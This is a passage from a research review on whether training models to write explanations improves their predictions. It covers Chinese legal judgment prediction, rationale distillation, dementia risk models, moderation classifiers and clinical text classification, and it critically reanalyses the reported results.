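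In *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, Deng, Pei and colleagues object to court views as explanations because the reasons may be specious and don't represent the whole analysis that leads to the result. They propose a syllogism instead. In the café case, the major premise would be Article 269. The minor premise would set out who acted, with what intention, what interest he harmed, and what he did when and where. The conclusion would apply the article to those elements and give the charge and sentence.

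The result is easier to follow step by step, but it isn't what the court wrote. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and 22 people with legal training corrected them for 11,239 cases. That is far fewer cases than the patterns can extract from published judgments, and the method requires human annotation again.

### Court views as an auxiliary task

Ye and colleagues left open whether generating the charge and the reasons together would improve both. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2021, focusing on the labels. They trained mT5 on 10,000 cases to write the article, then the charge, then the sentence. Some versions then also wrote the court view, the text of the article, or both. The table gives the results on 12,810 test cases. The sentence error is a distance on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better.

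| What the model learned to write | Article macro-F1 | Charge macro-F1 | Sentence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label only (three separate models) | 0.429 | 0.499 | 1.969 |
| All three labels, none based on another | 0.431 | 0.455 | 1.927 |
| Article, charge, sentence in one sequence | 0.469 | 0.512 | 1.878 |
| The same, then the court view | 0.498 | 0.530 | 1.846 |
| The same, then the article's text | 0.486 | 0.515 | 1.844 |
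| The same, then both | 0.481 | 0.521 | 1.840 |

Adding court views raised macro-F1 from 0.469 to 0.498 for articles and from 0.512 to 0.530 for charges. Adding the article's text helped less on both. Using both texts did not raise either score further, though the error in predicted sentence length was very slightly lower.

Putting the labels in one sequence instead of using separate models improved article prediction by 0.040, which was more than the court views then added. It improved charge prediction by 0.013, and the court views added another 0.018. Overall, the explanations helped about as much as putting the labels in one sequence.

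Huang and colleagues give one score for each version and report no repeated runs or significance tests. The differences are more trustworthy on some scores than on others. Micro-F1, which counts every prediction equally, rose from 0.824 to 0.839 for charges when the model learned court views, or roughly 190 more correct cases. With a test set this large, chance differences in which cases are included would typically move the score by only about 0.003, so they are unlikely to explain the gain alone.

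Macro-F1 is less reliable because it gives a charge with two test cases the same weight as one with two thousand. If the model finds one of those two cases after previously finding neither, and raises no false alarms, the F1 for that charge rises from 0 to 0.67, which adds 0.0033 to the average over 200 charges. Chance improvements of this size on six charges would be enough to produce the whole gain of 0.018.

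Huang and colleagues used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. Court views raised macro-F1 on that set too, from 0.526 to 0.538 for articles and from 0.558 to 0.581 for charges. The article's text lowered the charge score from 0.558 to 0.543. The version with both texts had the best article score on the validation set, though it had scored below court views alone for articles on the test set. The benefit of court views therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain. The ranking of the other versions could easily change with a different random start or a different 10,000 training cases.

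It is also unclear which part of the court views helped. A court view repeats the charge as well as giving the reasons for it, so a model that learns to write court views gets extra practice at predicting the label. Camburu and colleagues controlled for this kind of problem with a decoder that reproduced the input sentences. Huang and colleagues had no similar control, such as a model trained on court views with the charge removed.

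### Order and quantity of data

Huang and colleagues also tested all six orders of article, charge and sentence. With every order, the model predicted articles better than one trained on articles alone, even when it predicted the article first and so could not draw on the charge or sentence. This fits the earlier account of how an auxiliary task can improve a label that comes before it.

Knowing the law article helped the model a good deal in predicting the charge, and vice versa. As a lawyer would expect, the article and charge helped it predict the sentence more than the sentence helped it predict them. But the model predicted the sentence better before the charge than after it, because a wrong charge then couldn't mislead it. Its sentence predictions were significantly worse when it wrote the court view first, as a judge would, and it also did best when it wrote the article's text last.

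The advantage also shrank as the training data grew. Huang and colleagues compared models that learned one label with models that wrote the labels and then the court view, and both kept improving with more data. The researchers suspect that learning related tasks together stops helping once there is enough data. The table's models were trained on 10,000 cases, only about 5% of the roughly 200,000 available, so the gains it shows probably overstate what court views add when data is plentiful. They may be a fair estimate for a legal system with few published judgments.

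### What the text of a statute can add

Each article number has exactly one text, so once the model has written "Article 269", the correct wording is fixed regardless of the facts of the case. The text therefore adds no information about the case beyond the number, and readers can get it more reliably from the statute book.

Writing out a statute's text can still be useful in training. To a model, "Article 269" is little more than an arbitrary name, but the article's text mentions theft, violence and resisting arrest, words that also appear in the facts of cases. Learning to write the text may help the model associate the number with the conduct it covers, which should matter most for articles with few examples.

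The usual way to use statutes is text matching, in which a model reads the facts next to each article in turn and decides whether the article applies. Huang and colleagues compared this with training the model to write the article number and then its text:

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article number only | 0.757 | 0.429 | 0.37 |
| Text matching | 0.770 | 0.431 | 64.74 |
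| Article number, then its text | 0.817 | 0.488 | 0.37 |

Text matching had to go through 183 articles, so it took about 175 times as long, and it was barely more accurate than using no statute text. Writing the text gave a clear improvement without slowing the program, which can stop after the article number.

This gain of 0.059 in macro-F1 is much larger than the 0.017 that the article's text added to the full sequence of labels. The two versions score almost the same, 0.488 and 0.486. The model apparently learns much the same thing about an article from the charge as from the statute's words, so a model that has one gains little from the other.

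### The burning-alcohol case

Huang and colleagues argue that these texts also explain the model's predictions, even wrong ones, and illustrate this with a case. The defendant had quarrelled with the victim over something trivial and bore a grudge. He set fire to alcohol in a tea jar and threw it at the victim, burning the victim's face, neck and hands. The injury was minor, and the defendant turned himself in. The court convicted him of intentional injury under Article 234 and sentenced him to eight months.

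The model predicted Article 114, a charge of arson and a sentence of 36 months. In its court view, it wrote that the defendant had deliberately set a fire and endangered public safety, without serious consequences. Its text for Article 114 gave a sentencing range of three to ten years.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the predicted article with the correct one and let the model continue from there. This time it wrote "intentional injury" and a sentence of six months, which was two months shorter than the real sentence. Its earlier prediction had been 28 months too long. The new court view said that the defendant had intentionally injured another person and caused minor injuries.

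The first answer is coherent if Article 114 applies. Arson under that article requires a danger to the public, so the model claimed one in the court view. The minimum sentence is three years, which the model gave to a man who had surrendered. A lawyer who compared the court view with the facts would see that the facts mention no danger to anyone but the victim, and could trace the long sentence to the wrong article.

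Swapping the article is also better evidence than the text alone, because it is an experiment on the model. The charge, the sentence and the court view all changed when Huang and colleagues changed only the article. In this case, at least, all three depended on the article the model had already written.

But the mistake was in the choice of article, and the experiment doesn't show what caused it. The model chose Article 114 from the facts alone, before it wrote anything about public safety. It may simply have linked the word "burning" with arson. One could test this by changing the facts, for example by having the defendant throw boiling water, and checking whether the model still chose Article 114. The court view gives the reason a court would need for an arson conviction, which may not be why the model chose the article.

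Huang and colleagues give only this one case, so it is unknown how often correcting the article also corrects everything else. They do show that the model's answers are generally consistent with each other. Certain articles, charges and sentences occur together in real judgments, and the model's predictions had much the same pattern, even in cases where its sentence was wrong by a year or more. A reader therefore can't take agreement between the charge, the sentence and the reasons as a sign that any of them is right.

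### Small models that write the court view first

The results of Huang and colleagues count against putting the court view before the labels. In *Exploring Lightweight Large Language Models for Court View Generation*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) prompted current language models with fewer than 2 billion parameters either to write a court view and then the charge, or to give the charge directly. They conclude that writing the court view first helps models of up to 1 billion parameters but hurts larger ones.

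Much of this seems to depend on how well the models follow instructions. Hou and colleagues discuss the comparison in the zero-shot setting, where the models had an instruction but no training on the task, and they describe no comparison of the two orders after fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma, two of the model families, almost failed at predicting charges in this setting and often used the wrong format. InternLM, one of the larger models, followed a two-step instruction poorly and did better when it only had to name the charge.

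Their main results, for prompts that ask for a court view and then a charge, show how little some of these models managed before training. These are the figures for one of the three test sets:

| Model (parameters) | ROUGE-1 before fine-tuning | Charge accuracy before | ROUGE-1 after | Charge accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 3.4 | 59.9% | 79.3 | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 3.3 | 2.8% | 78.7 | 93.4% |
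| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 29.4 | 5.7% | 79.0 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 37.3 | 71.6% | 81.0 | 93.3% |
| InternLM2.5 (1.8 billion) | 3.0 | 0.03% | 82.2 | 93.5% |

Hou and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen3 model and Gemma gained most clearly from writing the court view first. The Qwen3 model named the right charge in 60% of cases, but its court views shared almost no words with the real ones. It apparently wrote very little that resembled a court view, so court-style reasoning is very unlikely to have helped it. Gemma often gave a charge that was close in meaning to the right one but not in the correct legal terms, and writing a court view may have helped it use the proper wording.

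The evidence for a dividing line at 1 billion parameters is also weak, because it comes from a handful of models that differ in much more than size. Only the two Qwen3 models belong to the same family. After fine-tuning, all five models had nearly the same accuracy, so the failures that dominate the comparison had disappeared. Liang and colleagues saw something similar with images. Explaining first helped one model before fine-tuning, but answering first was better afterwards.

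The scoring makes these results even harder to compare with earlier ones. Hou and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the generated court view contains the name of the right charge. A text that mentions both theft and robbery would therefore count as correct in either kind of case, and one that describes the right charge without naming it would count as an error.

They also report a macro-F1 score, but it is almost entirely a restatement of accuracy. If every correct case counts as a hit and every wrong one only as a miss, there are no false alarms. Precision is then 1, recall equals the accuracy a, and

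F1 = 2a/(1 + a)

For the larger Qwen3 model, the formula converts an accuracy of 93.28% to 96.52%, the figure reported. It also reproduces nearly every other score in that column and the 92.75% that Hou and Zeng report for their own model. One of the two exceptions, a score of 94.49% where the formula gives 91.49%, looks like a typing error. Hou and colleagues copied the other, a score of 71.2% for an older system, from earlier work.

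A real macro-F1 would fall sharply if a model ignored rare charges, but the score from this formula doesn't. The earlier classifier that answered "theft" for all 90 thefts and 10 robberies had a macro-F1 of 0.47, and the formula would give it 0.95. Hou and colleagues report that their best court-view writer beats the older system by about 36% on macro-F1, but that figure compares two different quantities. Its lead on accuracy is about 3%.

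### Reasons and sentences together

Written reasons should help most in sentencing, since the law sets a range and the circumstances determine the place within it. The 2026 version of *LegalChainReasoner* focuses on this step. The model receives the facts and the correct charge, then writes the court's reasons and the prison term in one text. The stated reason for not predicting the charge is that earlier systems already do so with more than 95% accuracy. In a check with predicted charges, accuracy was over 99%, but the data covers only 12 common crimes. On the 200 charges of Huang and colleagues, the best micro-F1 was 0.839.

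The system also gives the model statutes restructured as "legal chains". A language model breaks each statute into triplets of a premise (the conduct), a situation (how serious it was) and a conclusion (the range of sentences), and legal experts check them. For robbery, the premise might be taking property by force, the situation no aggravating circumstances, and the conclusion a sentence of three to ten years. A small network turns each chain into a vector, and the language model receives these vectors before the facts.

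The table gives the average error of the predicted sentence in months, on 1,200 test cases.

| Base model | No added law | Statutes as plain text | Legal chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.29 | 18.88 | 15.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.57 | 18.11 | 15.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.47 | 18.01 | 15.74 |
| Lawyer-Llama-13B | 16.98 | 14.73 | 13.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.75 | 14.20 | 13.85 |

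Unlike an ordinary sentence predictor, this system writes reasons along with the sentence and has access to the law, and the paper credits both features. It says that predicting sentences in isolation is less effective, because the models that also write reasons generally had smaller errors than the specialised predictors.

The first column, however, already includes the effect of writing reasons, and that effect is unimpressive. In the 2025 version of *LegalChainReasoner*, NeurJudge, the best of the specialised predictors, had an average error of 17.37 months. Three of the five models without added law beat it by at most 0.6 months, and the other two were three to five months worse. On root mean square error, which penalises large misses more heavily, all five did worse than NeurJudge, scoring 26.79 or above against its 25.57.

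Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, since NeurJudge is a different kind of network from the language models. A clean test would train the same Llama model once to write only the sentence and once to write the reasons as well, but the paper doesn't report one. It does show that the legal chains reduced every model's error by two to seven months when the joint writing stayed the same. The improvement over older systems therefore seems to come mostly from the added law.

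The form in which the models received the law also mattered. Plain statutes helped four of the models but made Llama's predicted prison sentences less accurate, which the paper attributes to an overload of legal knowledge. The same chains cut Llama's error to 15.41 months when encoded as vectors, but only to 16.96 when the model read them as text. But on a separate set of 100 harder cases, which China's Supreme People's Court selected to guide other judges, plain statutes reduced Llama's error from 38.85 months to 26.53.

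Llama's result on the ordinary cases also shows that better reasons don't guarantee better sentencing predictions. With plain statutes, its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words shared in order with the court's text, rose from 40.4 to 45.1, but its predicted sentences moved further from the court's.

Rules checked whether each generated opinion named the right defendant, described the right legal situation, and gave a sentence within the range for the situation it described. The best system, Lawyer-Llama with legal chains, passed these checks 99.4%, 67.2% and 78.5% of the time. The paper multiplies the three rates to get a combined score of 52.39%, compared with 46.66% with plain statutes and 40.12% with no added law.

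A product like this equals the share of opinions that pass every check only if the three kinds of error are independent. Based on the separate rates alone, that share could be anywhere from 45% to 67%. The sentence check can also be too lenient because it relies on the situation described in the generated text. If the model wrongly describes a large fraud as a small one and then gives a light sentence, it fails the situation check but still passes the sentence check.

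A model can describe a case correctly but give a sentence that doesn't fit it. BART, an older text model, described the situation correctly in 65.3% of cases, almost as often as the best system, but its sentence fitted the situation in only 12.2%. In one case, masked men with knives had robbed two petrol stations. BART correctly identified the crime as robbery and cited Article 263, but gave the defendant 30 months, six months below that article's minimum.

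## Does learning to write explanations make the labels more accurate?

Learning to write explanations can make the labels more accurate, but the gain is usually small and depends heavily on how the model is trained. Huang and colleagues got slightly more accurate labels by also training a model on court views, but their experiment couldn't show what caused the improvement. Researchers have tested the possible causes more directly on other tasks.

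### Four possible causes

An explanation may contain information that the label lacks. For example, the label "robbery" doesn't show which words in a long description mattered, whereas the court's reasons include the violence and its purpose.

Learning to write those reasons may also improve the network's shared representations, the internal summaries of the input that both tasks use. Or the extra text may act as regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training examples. A network that must predict a 148-word court view for each case has less freedom to memorise 10,000 labels, and that might hold even if the words were nonsense. Finally, accuracy may improve because a model that writes its reasons first does much more computation before it answers.

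Each cause calls for its own control:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | As many additional labelled cases instead of explanations | The explanations help more |
| Better shared representations | Label-only training, with both models outputting only a label at test time | The model trained on explanations is more accurate |
| Regularisation | Shuffled or irrelevant explanations | The gain survives |
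| More computation | Meaningless filler of the same length before the label | The filler helps as much |

No single comparison isolates one cause. If a model trained on explanations is more accurate than one trained only on labels when both output only a label, extra computation can't be the reason. Regularisation still could be, so the experiment also needs a model trained on shuffled explanations. The effects of information and representations are harder to separate, because a model that outputs only a label can use what it learned from the explanations only through its representations.

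### Reasons from a larger model

In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues wanted to replace very large language models with small ones. They showed PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, about ten worked examples for each task, and it wrote a reason and an answer for every training input. They then trained a much smaller T5 model to produce the labels and the reasons under separate prompts. At test time, it gave only the label. The table shows the accuracy of the 220-million-parameter T5 when trained with all the human labels. ANLI is a harder set of inference problems, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems, so it isn't a classification task.

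| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | Common sense | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Reason, then label, in one sequence | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Separate prompts for label and reason | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

Hsieh and colleagues emphasised that training with reasons takes less data. With them, a model needed only 12.5% of the e-SNLI examples to beat one trained on all of them with labels alone. On the other three tasks, it needed 75%, 25% and 20% fewer examples. On ANLI, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained on 80% of the data, also beat PaLM itself.

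With the full e-SNLI dataset, adding explanations improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. The reduction in labels needed sounds more impressive because extra labels barely help at that point, so it would take a great many of them to match even a small improvement.

The small model wrote no reasons at test time, so extra computation cannot explain its gains. Regularisation still could, because the comparison did not include a version with shuffled or irrelevant reasons. The single sequence combines the reason and the label, and it also puts the reason first. Separate prompts may therefore have done better partly because the label did not depend on the model's own reasoning.

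### Scrambled explanations and filler

A later experiment varied the order separately. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small language models on three sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions. A larger model, which knew the right answers, wrote the explanations. These are the average accuracies over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

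| What the model learned to output | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then label | 69.9% |
| Label, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Shuffled explanation, then label | 32.7% |
| Label, then shuffled explanation | 72.0% |
| Label, then a few key words | 74.2% |
| Label, then words chosen with Word2Vec | 64.8% |

Explanations improved accuracy whether they came before or after the label, but they helped more after it, where they cannot affect the answer at test time. Shuffling the words in explanations placed after the label lowered accuracy by only about one point. Shuffling did much more harm when the explanation came first, because the model had to produce gibberish and base its answer on it. One model scored 20.5% on questions with two options, well below chance, so it must often have failed to name either option.

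Wadhwa and colleagues tested the computation theory by putting meaningless tokens before the label in place of an explanation. The accuracy of GPT-2, one of the three models, rose as they added up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and declined. It never matched the model's accuracy with real explanations.

Shuffled explanations may work because they still contain the words that connect the question to its answer, rather than because any extra text acts as regularisation. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, "strength" is informative anywhere in the sentence. The last two rows of the table support this reading. Key words worked as well as whole explanations when they were chosen by a method that estimates how much each word contributes to the label. Words picked with Word2Vec, an older technique that measures similarity between words, gave no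 gain, though they should have helped if any extra text were enough.

Key words may also help simply by repeating the label. Many of the explanations begin by stating the answer, as in "The answer is B because", so some of the gain may come from training on the label twice. The same may be true of court views that name the charge.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate replies in conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance. The model learned from 10,000 conversations, with or without explanations. Three language models supplied the training scores and explanations, and one of them also merged the explanations. The version trained with explanations had the lower test loss on all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities.

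The experiment also replaced the explanations with random words. On naturalness, averaged over seven test sets, the mean squared error was:

| Text that accompanied the score in training | Mean squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
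| The real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

Arbitrary text therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the improvement, which is a fair estimate of the effect of regularisation alone in this experiment. Relevant vocabulary adds about the same amount, and nearly half of the gain requires a real explanation. That last share is much larger than in the work of Wadhwa and colleagues, where word order hardly mattered. The exact shares could easily shift, because they come from one pass through the training data.

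The benefit also mostly carried over to unfamiliar conversations. Across 42 pairs of training and test sets for naturalness, explanations lowered the error in 38, raised it in three and left it the same in one. But the explanations came from the models that set the scores, so the student may have learned how those models score as much as what makes a reply natural.

This task resembles that of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models that reason before scoring, because it measured the loss on the score alone and didn't use the scores to train another model.

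### Explanations before the label can do harm

The most thorough negative result comes from *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models to predict from a person's health history whether they would develop dementia within five years. A language model that knew the outcome wrote the training explanations. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a person who later develops dementia gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

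Models trained on labels alone averaged 0.734. Models that wrote a free-form explanation first averaged 0.604, and those that reasoned in numbered steps averaged 0.592. The best explanation-first model reached 0.698, which was below the median for label-only training.

These averages cover 504 configurations, but the configurations are not all independent. They come from 72 trained models, each run with seven ways of choosing output tokens, and all were tested on the same 853 subjects. The paper calculates its extremely small P values as if the results were independent. Even so, a gap of 0.13 is too large and consistent to dismiss.

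Su and colleagues then kept the free-form explanations and moved them after the label:

| Base model | Label only | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

So the text of the explanations wasn't the problem. A clinical expert had also found a sample of them accurate and true to the records. But their writer already knew the outcome, while the model had to write its own explanation for a new patient without knowing it. This is the error propagation described earlier, in a setting where it is very hard to write a sound explanation before the outcome is known.

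The mistakes fit this account. The best explanation-first model wrongly predicted dementia for 86 people, compared with 26 for the best label-only model. The explanation-first model often treated high body weight, smoking or weak test scores as enough evidence of dementia. These factors belong in an explanation of why a patient became ill, but many people who stay healthy have them too.

Label-first training did slightly better than label-only training here, by 0.032 and 0.017, but with 853 test subjects these differences could be due to chance. On a second measure that gives more weight to the rare positive cases, Qwen3 did slightly worse with explanations than without. The experiment shows that putting the label first removes the harm, but it is much weaker evidence of a benefit.

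Writing out reasoning sometimes lowers a classifier's score because the model stops giving its output in the required format. *GRADE* (2026) fine-tuned a model to judge AI tutors using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The model scored 0.72 on one dimension of tutoring when it answered directly. Switching on its reasoning mode reduced the score to 0.22, because the model started solving the pupils' maths problems instead of outputting labels. Training on a larger, augmented dataset raised the score with reasoning to 0.72, the same as the original score for direct answers.

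In *Why2Speak* (2026), fine-tuning a model only on decisions about whether to intervene improved its direct answers but suppressed its written reasoning. A training objective that protected the reasoning preserved it in about 99% of cases, but the model's decisions were no better than those the original model made when it reasoned.

### Moderation classifiers that reason first

Companies use moderation classifiers, often called guardrails, to detect harmful requests to a language model and harmful replies from it. Many recent ones write their reasoning before giving a verdict. Two experiments compared these classifiers with ones trained from the same base model on labels alone.

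Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote when given the correct labels. They also trained a dual-mode version with reasoning in half of the examples and only a label in the rest, so that a user could switch the reasoning on or off. The table gives average F1 scores for detecting harm, first on ordinary safety benchmarks and then on custom policies, which are rules that weren't in the training data.

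| Training | Output at test time | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Label | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning, then label | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence reasoning | One sentence, then label | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Mixed | Label | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Mixed | Reasoning, then label | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the ordinary benchmarks, the mixed model did as well without writing its reasoning, so the improvement came from training, not from computation at test time. Single sentences of about 15 tokens worked as well as full reasoning traces of about 300. Writing the reasoning did help on unfamiliar policies, presumably because a model cannot have learned the right answers under a rule it has never seen and has to apply the rule to the case.

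*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found no benefit from training guardrails to reason before labeling. A Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters had an F1 score of 81.35 out of 100 when it learned to reason first and 81.42 when it learned only the labels. Both scores are averages over three training runs, with the same 127,465 examples and the same schedule. A T5 model with 220 million parameters did clearly worse when it reasoned first, scoring 72.97 against 80.02. Na also trained a label-only encoder with 395 million parameters, which scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guardrail. The encoder had newer pretraining, so its higher score doesn't show the effect of reasoning alone.

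The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Sreedhar and colleagues found a gain of only 0.009 on ordinary benchmarks when the model reasoned first. The spread across repeated outputs from the same trained models was typically below 0.005, but training the models again could produce larger differences. Their mixed model gained more, 0.015, when it gave only the label. Na didn't test a model that learned from reasoning but answered directly.

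*DT-Guard* (2026) describes a moderation classifier built on that combination. It trains on reasoning about the user's intent but outputs only labels. With 4 billion parameters, it beats several classifiers twice its size, but they were trained on different data, so the result doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

A classifier's average accuracy can also improve while it catches fewer harmful texts at the threshold a company would use. A company that screens millions of harmless messages can tolerate very few false alarms, so it sets a high threshold for blocking. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how many harmful texts a classifier catches when it may flag at most 1% of harmless ones. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters caught 40.0% when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning improved overall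 accuracy.

This happened because reasoning made the model overconfident. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote. With nearly all scores close to 0 or 1, no threshold can separate false alarms from correct detections. Chegini and colleagues recovered the strengths of both modes by combining their scores, which requires running both. Na found a similar gap, 44.8% against 10.1%, but between an encoder and a reasoning model with a different architecture.

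### What good explanations add

So far, the explanations have mostly come from large language models. Explanations written by crowd workers vary much more in quality. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied two collections of these for the same common-sense questions. The first, CoS-E, lowered label accuracy in several of the earlier T5 experiments. The writers of ECQA, a later collection, had to say why each option was right or wrong.

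Readers compared ECQA and CoS-E explanations on 120 questions. They judged that ECQA explanations added useful background knowledge in 85.8% of cases and CoS-E explanations in 30.0%. ECQA explanations also gave away the answer more often, in 83.3% of cases compared with 43.3%. In a separate test, readers who saw the explanation and the options but not the question picked the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% with CoS-E.

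Explanations that name the answer are just as good for readers, but they are a problem in an experiment on accuracy because a model can copy the answer and learn nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand. Only 59, or 4.8%, added knowledge without giving away the answer. Another 44.8% gave it away and added nothing, a fault known as label leakage. ECQA explanations always discussed the right option first, so the researchers shuffled the sentences to remove that clue.

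They then trained T5 models that received explanations as part of the input. One version included only 5% of the training explanations. At test time, every question came with a human-written explanation. The abstract reports that this improved performance by 47.22% for CoS-E and 57.14% for ECQA, both in relative terms. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 59.9% on the 59 clean CoS-E questions, or about 11 more correct answers, and from 55.0% to 86.4% on ECQA.

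The baseline makes even these gains look larger than they are, because it was a model trained without explanations but given one with each test question. The unfamiliar text seems to have disrupted its predictions, since adding CoS-E explanations lowered its accuracy over the whole test set from 57.0% to 46.1%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the model learning how to use the extra text.

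A third dataset, QuaRTz, supports this view. Its explanations are general statements, such as one about how density affects weight, and they don't give away the answer. A label-only model scored 70.9% without them. A model trained with 5% of the statements scored only 67.9%, even though it received them at test time. Training with all of them raised the score to 81.5%. Good explanations can help a model that reads them, but the evidence that 5% is enough comes mainly from datasets where the explanations give away the answer or the baseline is weak.

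The models also did worse without human explanations. With all the ECQA explanations in training and none at test time, accuracy fell to 38.1%. When T5 rather than people wrote the explanations, accuracy never exceeded 47%, compared with 57.0% for label-only training. These figures are more realistic because a classifier in use has no person to explain each new case.

An explanation in the input works differently from one the model learns to write, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to auxiliary tasks, but the findings on quality probably do. On common-sense questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that adding CoS-E explanations after the label made a T5 model less accurate, while Wadhwa and colleagues found a gain with explanations written by a language model. The two studies also used different models and training set-ups, but a model can't learn much from an explanation that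 is just "This word is most relevant".

### More explanations or more labels?

Someone who pays for explanations could spend the money on labels instead. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, compared the two on cancer pathology reports. The task was to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer had started in. They had 128,649 reports and 99,125 rationales, short passages that specialists had highlighted in support of the diagnosis.

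The researchers added each highlighted passage to the training data as a separate input with the same label as its report, so the models did not learn to highlight passages themselves. As a control, the researchers added an equal number of new, fully labelled reports. They ran the comparison on a standard medical text classifier and on one with an additional attention mechanism for phrases.

| Training data | Standard: accuracy | Standard: macro-F1 | With phrase attention: accuracy | With phrase attention: macro-F1 |
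|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| The same, plus 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| The same, plus 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Adding more reports helped more than adding rationales in every comparison. Rationales barely helped the standard classifier, but they raised the other classifier's macro-F1 about 70% as much as more reports did. This isn't surprising, since the rationales were highlighted passages averaging 14 words, while reports averaged almost 600. A model trained only on the rationales was right in 80.1% of cases. A model trained on reports with the rationales removed was right in 88.1%, nearly as many as one trained on complete reports.

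Adding a rationale to a report does not necessarily take the same time as labelling another report. A specialist who is already reading a report can highlight a passage quickly, but must read a new report from the start. However, most of the annotators in the film-review study by Zaidan and colleagues took about twice as long when they marked phrases as well as labels. If that ratio held in a hospital, one rationale would take about as long as one more label, and comparing equal numbers of each would be fair. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

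This study can't settle whether learning to write explanations helps, because the rationales were inputs. Any study claiming that explanations improve accuracy should still compare them with additional labels, as this one did. In a more relevant preliminary test, the models did worse when they had to predict which words the specialists had highlighted than when the passages served as extra examples. Court views avoid the trade-off between collecting explanations and collecting labels because each judgment already contains both.

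Some researchers accept a small drop in accuracy in exchange for more convincing explanations. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, added a training objective that rewards a classifier for giving more weight to human highlights than to random words from the same text. The words most important to the classifier's output then matched human judgment better, while accuracy fell slightly or hardly at all. Highlights used this way don't automatically improve the labels, although Zaidan and colleagues gained almost four points from theirs.

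### When gains appear

**Amount of data.** Explanations should help most when labels are scarce, and the court-view gains shrank as the training set grew. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a reasoning classifier on only 500 examples and got 0.828, almost as good as label-only training on the full set. But their main results include no label-only model trained on 500 examples, so they don't show how much the explanations helped. Label-only training can also do nearly as well with much less data. The encoder that Na trained reached 81.43 with a quarter of the labels and 82.90 with all of them. In the dementia study, label-only training's lead grew with more data. Going from 1,500 to 15,300 examples added 0.065 to the label-only score and about half as much to the score with free-form explanations first.

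**Model size.** There is no clear size threshold for when explanations help. Hsieh and colleagues found gains for T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) found that adding explanations to the input always helped smaller fine-tuned models but mostly failed to help large language models. However, the large models hadn't trained on explanations, so their size may not be the cause. In content moderation, small models seem to do worse when they have to reason before giving a label. The 220-million-parameter T5 lost seven points, while the larger Llama model lost none.

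Reasons help more when the answer takes several steps. With separate prompts, they added six points on ANLI and one on e-SNLI, an easier version of the same task. In moderation, Na found that a single weighted sum of the encoder's internal values already separated harmful from harmless text well, which leaves little for reasoning to add. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), which tested reasoning through prompts, without training, found no consistent benefit for classification, though subjective tasks gained more than objective ones. Reasons should probably help in applying Article 269 to the café case, since the model has to establish a theft, then violence, and then the purpose of the violence.

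**Quality of the explanations.** When Hsieh and colleagues used explanations from a 20-billion-parameter model instead of PaLM, the gain on ANLI shrank from 6.0 to 4.6 points, and the gain on arithmetic nearly disappeared. But as the dementia study showed, an accurate explanation can still teach the wrong thing if it mentions only what patients and healthy people have in common. Similarly, a court view that says the defendant "took another person's property" is accurate in the café case but fits theft as well as robbery.

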